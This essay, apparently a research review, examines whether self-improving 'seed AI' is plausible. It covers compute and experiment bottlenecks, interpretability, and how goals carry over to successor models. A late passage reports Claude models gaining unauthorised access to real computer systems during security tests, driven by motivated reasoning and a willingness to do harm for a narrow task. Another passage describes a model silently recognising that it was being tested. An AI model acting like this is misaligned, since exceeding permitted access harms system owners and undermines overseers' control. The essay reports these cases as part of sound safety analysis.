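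The exact figures are uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the 352 comes from extending a line to budgets thousands of times larger, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The total would still have to be 6.5 times larger to reach 22,000, although other work suggests that the 22,000 may be about ten times too high. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and they cite a podcast from September 2026 whose title attributes most of the progress in pre-training to data. If that is right, the many small decisions about what to put in the training set account for more of the progress, which would support Hanson's view. The study also stops at 2023, before the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. By one estimate, that change was equivalent to another tenfold increase in training compute.

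### Can AI supply the insights?

Human researchers produced all the ideas in these studies. If AI systems can now produce deep ideas of their own, the past rate of insight may be a poor guide to the future. The best evidence that they can comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude.

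*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes the division of labour. Alpöge had the idea of combining two very different methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". The proof is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier relative of the hypothesis. That argument depends on counting how many times over a function equals zero, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The new proof imitates it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that, for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, so a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge says Claude made tens of such contributions.

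These are insights by any ordinary standard, but they also drew on a great deal of content. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument uses most of the number theory of the past fifty years, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Claude produced the argument over months of work guided by Alpöge, not from a single request.

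Checking the proof took little work compared with finding it, and didn't require training a model. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

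Yudkowsky responded that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. The argument is strongest for parts of AI research with quick and reliable tests, such as making a piece of code run faster with the same output. It is weaker for ideas about new architectures, which are slower to test. A proof checker can reject a false step without any experiment, but exposing a false idea about training takes at least two training runs.

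Research also includes work that has no automatic test, and models are weaker at it. Epoch AI gives them tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and people grade the results as they would a colleague's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65 per cent.

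A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported an average of 82 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, but still found no task on which any of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Epoch AI studies AI but doesn't build it, and its set of tasks is small, so these results are limited evidence about research inside an AI company. The contrast with the Riemann proof may also be partly due to working conditions, because Claude had an expert to steer it and a checker that rejected every flawed attempt at the proof, whereas a research plan can look finished even when it is weak.

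The models in Epoch AI's test also preferred their own work to better work by humans. This could be a more serious weakness in a self-improving system than a shortage of ideas. A seed AI has to decide which of its ideas to keep, and it has to rely on its own judgement when no test can settle the choice.

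## The assumption that little computing power and few experiments are needed

A test can settle a choice between two ideas only if someone can afford to run it. The popular picture of a seed AI leaves this cost out. A program on an ordinary computer thinks of a better design for itself, installs it, and uses its new intelligence to think of the next one. The picture combines three claims:

- A seed AI can run on modest hardware.
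- It can keep improving without more hardware.
- It can find improvements by reasoning, without expensive tests.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a seed AI might need the world's largest supercomputer but make all its progress on that one machine. Another might fit on a laptop but need a warehouse full of chips to test its ideas.

### Hardware in the early texts

In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that the Transcend Point, where a seed AI can keep improving on its own, "almost certainly requires a basic minimum of power". He thought a vastly superior mind might be able to write a suitable program for a Mac Plus, a 1980s home computer, but found it improbable that any human or seed AI could.

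He did not know the minimum computing power needed. A crude imitation of the brain might take up a tenth of the internet of 2018 and still run at "glacial speeds". If human programmers were more efficient than the process that wires up a brain, a seed AI might run on the internet of 1998, or on a single supercomputer in 2018.

Wasteful code would have made runaway improvement easier. Suppose a seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to reach human-level intelligence because its code is inefficient. If it rewrites the code to be as efficient as a brain, it can maintain that intelligence on 1 per cent of the machine and use the other 99 per cent for further improvement. A seed AI that starts out efficient, on a tenth of a brain's power, has no such spare capacity. Yudkowsky thought it might stay at human level through two or three doublings of computing power. The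 claim that a seed AI can improve itself on its existing hardware was therefore strongest when that hardware was enormous.

In June 1999 someone on a mailing list asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building the AI. He replied that he needed "massive hardware", volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and the will of the computing community to do it. He worried about the hardware because ordinary programs no longer used all the power of new chips, so Intel might lose the income it needed to develop faster ones. His remedy was "scalable software", such as Deep Blue and Eurisko, which gets better, and not just faster, when it has more computing power. He wanted word processors and accounting programs to use this kind of software, so that people would keep buying faster chips and the industry would produce the machines he needed. Large neural networks fit his description of scalable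 software very well, although he had a different design in mind.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, access to hardware is one of the project's main goals. Yudkowsky had first meant to run the final program across the internet, but gave this up, largely because such a public project might attract protests and regulation. He then expected to rent supercomputers, which would probably cost a lot, and hoped that the suppliers would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye". The plan considers using a machine in a basement, renting a supercomputer for a few million dollars, or waiting for better hardware.

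The early texts also expect an AI to run tests, but they assume that tests are quick and use few resources. In the example of the concept list, the system runs a thousand searches before it installs the new routine, and the proposed codic cortex would run every line of a program on about 1,100 inputs. A test of this kind takes a fraction of a second on the AI's own machine. In the 1999 exchange, Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of building an artificial environment for the AI to learn in, because the AI was already native to a richer one, code. An AI working in code can try out almost any idea immediately and with almost no resources.

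### The brain in the basement

The basement became the standard image after Yudkowsky's live debate with Hanson in 2011. *Tracing the steps*, a later essay on the debate, attributes to him the scenario of "a brain in a box in a basement", in which an AI starts very small, improves by rewriting its own source code, and outcompetes the rest of the world. The image illustrated their disagreement well because Hanson expected growth to involve the whole economy.

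One reader of the essay instead understood the box as a safety measure. On this reading, Yudkowsky was asking what could go wrong even if developers tried to contain a potential superintelligence by isolating it, and the box could hold any amount of hardware. In later discussions, however, people have used the phrase for a small team with very little computing power, which is a much stronger claim than the one in the texts of 1998 to 2000.

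### Why trained networks need experiments

A programmer can work out on paper that the faster concept search works and that fourteen comparisons are always enough. The thousand test searches only guard against mistakes in the code.

The effects of most changes to a neural network's training can't be calculated like this. Suppose a researcher changes the rule for adjusting weights so that the early adjustments are larger. After the first step, every weight is slightly different from what it would have been, and each later step starts from those changed weights. No known theory lets the researcher work out from the rule alone whether the network will be better or worse after a million steps, so the researcher has to train it and measure the result.

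Training a small network takes much less compute, so the compute that research needs depends on how far researchers can trust small tests. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quantifies this. A company with as much compute for research as for its largest training run can run one full-size experiment. It can instead run a thousand useful experiments if results from networks trained with a thousandth of the compute carry over reliably to full size. Some results don't carry over, as the Transformer and OpenAI's 2020 recipe for dividing a training budget showed.

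This is also where a cleverer researcher could save the most computing power. An AI that learned as much from tests at a millionth of full size as people learn at a thousandth could run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. It would still be experimenting, but the supply of chips would limit it less.

According to Whitfill and Wu, better software alone does not have this effect. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, an old experiment needs only half the compute. But the company will also use the method to make its next large model more powerful, and a test that matches that model in size takes as much compute as before.

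### What companies spend on research

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10 per cent, went to final training runs, including the one for GPT-4.5. Final training runs are those that produced the released versions, so the test runs that prepared for them are left out. Epoch AI based the estimate on reports of OpenAI's total compute expenses and on its own estimates of what the released models had cost to train. OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips that year, so its cloud bills covered nearly all its computing. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion.

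Finding a method therefore takes far more computing power than using it. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what works from a leading company could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. Likewise, a seed AI that already had the method might manage with hardware far too weak for finding it.

AI systems that write code now use chips that could otherwise run experiments, such as training test networks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share itself is not public, so it could have risen from 0.1 to 10 per cent, leaving most of the compute for other work, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, leaving only half.

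### A six-week delay that costs three days

If most of the research happens outside the final training run, a company that postpones the run should lose little time, provided the research continues. Anthropic recently moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026, in a sequel to a September essay that had called for a slowdown in AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

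The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. It assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues throughout, and Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because whatever Anthropic's researchers discover in November and December can go into the run that starts in January, so the model comes later but is better. Amodei's description can still be correct, because six weeks may decide which company is ahead even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

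The same group has estimated the effects of stronger measures, including a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) covers another of these measures, a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable, whether through experiments, data generation, training or running AI researchers.

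| Measure | Estimated delay | Event delayed |
|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities, from January 2027 | about a year | Intelligence explosion |

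*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the group's model, that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day one by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

These figures come from models and rough estimates, not observation. The measures also differ in more than what they restrict, since the cap stays in force while the training delay happens once. The cap covers final training runs and AI labour as well as experiments. The estimates therefore can't prove that experiments matter. But they show that forecasters who take an intelligence explosion very seriously assume a company short of research compute would progress much more slowly, however many AI researchers it had in principle.

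### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

Economists describe how far labour can replace compute with a standard formula. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *K* the compute for experiments, each as a multiple of today's level. With equal weights, research output is

output = (½ × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is higher the more easily good thinking can make up for missing experiments. Today *K*, *L* and output all equal 1. Suppose AI raises labour to 100 while compute for experiments stays at 1.

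If σ is 0.5, both exponents are −1:

1. Compute contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5.
2. Labour contributes ½ × 1/100 = 0.005.
3. Output is 1 ÷ 0.505, or 1.98.

If σ is 2, the inner exponent is ½ and the outer one is 2:

1. Compute contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5.
2. Labour contributes ½ × √100 = 5.
3. Output is 5.5², or 30.25.

The same hundredfold increase in labour therefore doubles research output in one case and raises it thirtyfold in the other. The next table adds two intermediate values and a much larger increase. (At σ = 1 the formula above breaks down, and output is √*K* × √*L*.)

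| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

When σ is below 1, adding labour can raise output only up to a ceiling, but that ceiling may be very high. At σ = 0.9, a company could do research hundreds of times as fast as today before the shortage of chips stopped further gains, so a compute bottleneck need not prevent a dramatic change.

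The equal weights are only an illustration. If companies spend efficiently, each weight should match that input's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries account for about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third for labour and two thirds for compute, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies output by 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and by 16 at σ = 2. Both results are lower than with equal weights because labour is a smaller part of the process.

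Whitfill and Wu apply this to an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, an explosion depends on whether *r*, the return to software research, is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, and an explosion is possible only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

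### Two estimates of the same number

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they compared the price of compute with researchers' wages, and the amount of compute with the number of employees. When one input becomes cheaper, companies buy more of it. If they can easily use it in place of the other, they buy so much more that its share of the budget rises; otherwise, its share falls.

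Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and its share of spending rose. In the first version of the calculation, this gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other. At that value, a software explosion would be possible without more chips.

The second version counts full-size experiments instead of raw compute. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest models come to need ten times as many calculations, one full-size experiment costs five times as much. On this measure, the companies spent a larger share of their money on experiments when experiments became more expensive, as people do when they have no substitute for something. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra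 experiments.

The version that uses only raw compute has better data. But adding the size of the largest models to the calculation completely changes the answer, which should not happen if raw compute is the right measure. This is evidence for the version that includes model size.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for the same company and year imply that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. The two sources probably define training differently, but the gap is very large. The fixed ratio also makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company and year, and Whitfill and Wu concede that their second estimate could be "badly wrong"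 as a result.

They repeated the calculation in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar, but one check deserves more attention than they give it. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the first version's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. This is below the line between possible and implausible explosions, although the margin of error spans both sides. At about this level, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply output by seven or eight, not by thirty or more.

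*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven colleagues a year later, calls the findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, but their answers would have to be very precise. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the staff alone multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2. Few managers could distinguish between these gains, yet the two values of σ lead to very different forecasts once AI multiplies the labour by a hundred.

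Some forecasts leave out the need for compute and experiments. Tadepalli notes that the model of capability and efficiency covers only how well AI labour can replace human labour, and that a shortage of compute for experiments could still prevent an intelligence explosion.

Fixed hardware could limit progress even if experiments cost nothing, because some methods help only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case:

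ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation, that past methods have worked best at large scale because researchers were looking for methods to suit growing budgets. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work without additional compute, and might find some.

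### A human-level mind on a gaming card

Steven Byrnes makes the strongest case that advanced AI will need very little computing power. In 2025 he argued that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that AI that learns more like the brain eventually will. He thinks the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its whole surface. About 25,000 genes have to specify this algorithm along with the rest of the body, so he thinks it must be fairly simple. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so researchers may still discover it.

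Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming card, or something like it, would be enough to train such an AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He expects training to need about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, so a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10^22. He also thinks that once the new kind of AI first does something impressive, getting to superintelligence would take at most about thirty person-years of work.

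If he is right, there would be almost no shortage of experiments, even if researchers' labour were useless without full-size ones. One reader who discussed his argument estimated that 3 × 10^23 calculations cost about $200,000. At that price, a complete training run would cost about $13,000, and a company could run 375,000 of them with the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

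In terms of Bostrom's equation, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be so low under the new approach that progress would be very fast even if people, rather than a seed AI, did all the research. Self-improvement would only shorten an already short period. He does not expect anyone to find the algorithm by thought alone, and believes that the researchers to watch are those who experiment with small "toy models". Like Yudkowsky at first, he argues that cheap hardware and small experiments are enough.

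Several readers disputed the hardware estimate. One calculated that the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain, at one byte each, would fill 100 terabytes, far more than the memory of any gaming card. Byrnes had argued in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information that can't be compressed further. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which a good gaming card can hold. The two estimates differ by a factor of 8,000, and nobody can yet read the contents of a brain to find out which is closer to the truth.

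Other readers doubted that the algorithm is simple, because parts of it may arise as the brain develops instead of being encoded directly in the genes. One also noted that several alternatives to the Transformer perform only about as well as it does, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. But the alternatives may share a limitation that a very different algorithm would not have, so their similar performance is weak evidence about brains.

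A more general objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes answered by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, which in 2025 carried a million-dollar prize and was still unproved, but this did not mean that the proof had to be intricate. Claude and Alpöge have since found a proof that is very long, though a shorter one may exist. The comparison supports his point that valuable discoveries can remain unmade for a long time, but not that they will be simple. Byrnes also expected language models to remain productivity aids, comparable to a search engine, and not to find the new approach themselves. Claude's part in the proof is some evidence against this.

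The brain is good evidence that an efficient learner can exist, but much weaker evidence about how much work it takes to find one, because evolution produced the brain through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error in animals. Human researchers have advantages over evolution, including the ability to plan and a finished brain to study. Byrnes thinks that with these advantages they will probably need another 5 to 25 years to find one.

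## The assumption of one codebase that understands itself

A seed AI was expected to study its own design directly, whereas brain researchers have to study a mind from outside. This assumes that the system's intelligence lies in code it can read and understand, and that the system is a single program with a clear boundary, which improves only itself.

The early texts clearly assume that the AI's design would be understood. Elisson's makers were to explain every level of its design to it, and in a 2008 post Yudkowsky recalled telling an admirer of neural networks that not knowing how they solve problems was a defect rather than an attraction. The texts are less consistent about whether the AI would be a single, self-contained program. In the 1999 plan, copies of Aicore Two around the world would have shared their tricks. The self-contained program comes from the revised plan and from the debate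 with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky expected "a single coherent cognitive system" to take off.

### What a language model would find inside itself

Suppose someone asks a language model to improve itself and gives it every file its developers have. It can read the training code, which specifies the training process but not what the model learned from it. It can also read the scaffold, change it and run the new version at once. But almost all of the model's knowledge is stored in its weights, and it has no special access to them. The weights process the text the model takes in but are not part of that text, so the model has to open the weights file with a tool, as any other program would.

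A model would learn little from reading the file of its own weights. If each of Llama 70B's 70 billion weights takes five tokens to write down, and the model can read a million tokens at a time, it would have to read the file in 350,000 parts. The file is also just a list of numbers, with no names, comments or sections. Yudkowsky's codic cortex was meant to work out what each line of a program does, but a single weight may contribute to answers about both chemistry and French.

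### How far interpretability has come

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained AI do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of this aim by Elhage and colleagues, who compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. If researchers achieved this, a trained AI could decompile itself, edit the resulting code and be something like a seed AI after all.

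Progress in understanding neural networks was slow, partly because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts, so researchers trained a second network to separate the concepts. Even then, according to the Anthropic post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, people needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words.

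Anthropic's interpretability team no longer has full understanding of models as its main aim. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also changed its priorities because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

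Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such translator. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers record the numbers at one point inside a model while it processes a text.
2. A copy of the model turns these numbers into a description in words.
3. Another copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
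4. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the translator to find cases where the model had internally registered a situation as a test without saying so. The translator's training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

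A translator of this kind describes what a network is representing at one moment, but doesn't identify the weights that produced the representation. An AI that used one on itself might learn that it had confused two dates, but not which weights to change to avoid repeating the mistake.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence. The image network's last layer looked incoherent mainly because its architecture was flawed and the tools were weak. With ordinary later improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

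*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives this view some support. In models with public weights, single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also found that most methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An AI that tried to train a fault out of itself could end up hiding the fault in the same way. As testingthewaters points out, outsiders cannot tell whether the new results apply to the leading companies' models, because those models' architectures are secret. And even if an AI knew what each of its neurons responded to, it would still have to work out how to design a better network.

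### Does self-improvement need self-understanding?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that it does, at least for a system that improves itself without outside help. They start from a question the mathematician John von Neumann asked about how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. He thought machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build ever more complex ones. His self-copying machine had a body and a tape that described the body. The body used the tape to build a second body, then gave it a copy of the tape.

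Programs can contain a description of themselves in the same way. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that some programs can obtain their own complete code and work on it. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a self-improving program, which they write as *M* ∘ *V* ∘ *f*<sub>T</sub>:

1. The program obtains its own code.
2. It simulates what that code would do for up to *T* steps (*f*<sub>T</sub>). Without a limit, the simulation might never end.
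3. It evaluates the result (*V*).
4. It modifies the code accordingly (*M*), and the new version starts again from the beginning.

They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself in this formal setting only if it starts with such a structure, and they call this the introspection threshold. In practice, a system would have to build a model of itself, use it to predict its own behaviour, compare that prediction with what it does, and change itself to correct the difference. Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". As evidence of a barrier, they cite experiments in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. The gains stop after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions can make the answers worse.

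A simpler explanation for these results is that the model has no reliable test of its answers. A system that can't tell a better version from a worse one will stall even if it has a perfect description of itself. Zhang and colleagues themselves prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. A system with a good test can improve with very little self-knowledge. Human researchers have made neural networks far better since 2012 without being able to read the weights or their own brains. The conjecture may still hold for a system that has to direct every change from its self-description, but AI companies don't work under that restriction.

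In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could take over its own development only if it could rewrite the standard textbook on AI as well as its own source code. Rewriting the textbook requires knowing how to build minds in general, which a model can know without being able to read its own weights.

He also allowed that researchers might smoothly improve an AI to average human ability when it does many things well but cannot handle self-modification. He thought this less likely than the alternatives, and said it would count against him to some degree. Language models have developed much like this. He did not expect such an AI to improve smoothly past the level of a very smart human without gaining insight into its own workings and taking off. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis is beyond most very smart people, yet nobody, including Claude, can read its weights line by line. Claude's abilities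 are still too uneven for this to settle whether he was right.

### What is the "self"?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the "self" in "self-improvement" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process of improvement feeds back into itself. The word also suggests a single system that persists through the improvement, but the paper's definition doesn't require one. The paper compares three routes to improvement with ways humans became more capable: code and designs with genetic evolution, data (including papers, proofs and software tools) with culture, and groups of agents with the division of labour.

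| What happens | What improves | What stays the same | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model edits its scaffold | Its tools, memory and working procedure | The weights | Code |
| A model produces its own training data | The weights | Usually the design of the network | Data |
| A model helps to train a successor | The next model | The old model | Code and data |
| Many copies work in one company | The way they divide the work | Each copy's weights | Groups of agents |

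**Editing the scaffold** is closest to the original idea, because the scaffold is readable code and a change takes effect at once. Several experimental systems do this. To check whether the scaffold or the model that edited it has improved, a researcher can run a different model in the edited scaffold. If the edits help that model too, the improvement is in the scaffold.

**Producing training data** can change the weights without anyone understanding them. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem once in twenty attempts. It makes 200 attempts, a checker keeps the ten or so that are right, and the developers train the model on those. Its success rate rises, and it can move on to harder problems. Genewein and colleagues give AlphaZero as an example of a system that reached superhuman play by training on its own data while its design stayed fixed. The checker is essential because if developers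 train each generation on the unfiltered output of the last, the data gradually lose variety, which researchers call model collapse. Zhang and colleagues point out that model collapse would harm even a system with a perfect model of itself.

Training a successor does not improve the old model. The old model may spend months writing the successor's code, choosing its data and testing it, but its own weights do not change. The improvement is to the line of models, or to the company that owns them. This is consistent with Good's argument, which was about machines that design other machines. The loop of improvement continues as long as each model helps to build the next.

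**Copies in one company** blur the boundary further. If one copy finds a better way to debug a program and writes it in a shared file, a thousand others can use it a minute later. Division of labour could create another feedback loop. Specialised agents need fewer resources for the same work, the company uses the savings to run more agents, and a larger group can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues write that the specialisation so far is often superficial. The "specialists" may be the same model with different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel. It is still unclear whether identical models can benefit from working together in the way different specialists can.

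Here the self-improving system is the whole company, including its staff, chips and tests. Its boundary is unclear, because a company that adopts a rival's published method makes the rival's researchers part of its own improvement process.

### Do the gains stay in one place?

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about whether one project could keep its improvements to itself. Hanson argued that leaks of information, shared standards and competitors' dependence on one another's products all narrow the leader's advantage. He thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more evenly than those from earlier revolutions in the history of life, mainly because information had come to leak more easily, and he expected this trend to continue.

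Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs would find it very hard to trade what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, they are in effect thinking in different languages. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI written in different code. He noted that AI programs of the time rarely imported ready-made knowledge from one another, and that only a few algorithms had come into general use.

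Hanson answered that new technologies start out in many incompatible forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then converge. Once a standard emerges, competitors can copy improvements to it.

The convergence that Hanson expected has happened. Almost all language models are Transformers, so a better component for one is worth testing in the others. Researchers also publish many of their methods. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and also finished translators for popular models with public weights.

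Yudkowsky was right that the internal content of differently trained systems is hard to exchange, since nobody can copy a block of weights from one network into another and expect it to work. But ordinary text has worked well enough for sharing knowledge, though he thought AIs would need a special language for it. Developers can train one model on solutions written by another. He made an exception for AIs deliberately built alike, which covers the many copies of one model.

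But sharing does not guarantee that projects stay close together. Suppose a new method takes six months to leak. At today's pace, the company that found it is six months ahead. If AI makes that company's research ten times as fast, the same six-month lead equals five years of progress at today's pace. Companies also keep some methods secret, and a rival with too few chips may be unable to use the ones that leak.

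Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs traded every improvement among themselves, biological humans could not install any of them. Today's sharing of progress makes it less likely that one AI will far outpace all the others, but the AIs together could still far outpace people.

### What happens to the goals

A seed AI was supposed to keep its goals while it changed everything else. In the concept search example, the AI can compare the old program with the new one and confirm that the part containing its goals is the same. Larger changes would need a stronger guarantee. The only way Yudkowsky saw in 2008 to get a Friendly AI was for people who deeply understood intelligence to build a mind that could prove its changes correct, or at least not catastrophic. Such an AI would sometimes have to postpone an improvement because nobody had verified the AI's goals well enough. A Gödel machine has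 a similar safeguard, because it judges every rewrite by its current utility function.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to follow what its programmers had intended by its goals, even if the wording had to change. If a later researcher showed that the programmers' whole philosophy of friendliness was mistaken, an ideal AI would redesign itself to follow the better one.

Developers influence a language model's goals through training, and no passage of code contains those goals. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that develops methods, environments and datasets to make Claude helpful, harmless and honest. The result can differ from what the developers wanted. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor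 operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. No one wrote these tendencies as code, so developers cannot remove them by deleting a line. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, changing a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A model that helps to train its successor therefore has the same problem as its developers. Suppose it selects 10,000 honest answers as training examples to pass on its honesty. The successor may become honest in general, or only in conversations that resemble the examples. The old model can test for the difference, but it cannot look up the goal in the successor's weights or in its own.

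The economist Joshua Gans saw a possible safeguard in this. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which can improve only by building other, specialised AIs. To seize more resources, it would have to build an AI whose goal is to accumulate power. That AI would become stronger than its maker, would have a different goal, and would keep everything it took. A paperclip AI that could foresee this would not switch the new AI on.

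Gans's argument depends on the specialist having a goal of its own. If the paperclip AI could reliably give the specialist its own goal, the two would have no conflict and the safeguard would disappear. Opaque weights make that transfer harder, which supports his argument. But the AI must also recognise the danger and be free to refuse to create the specialist, and today the company decides whether to train a successor.

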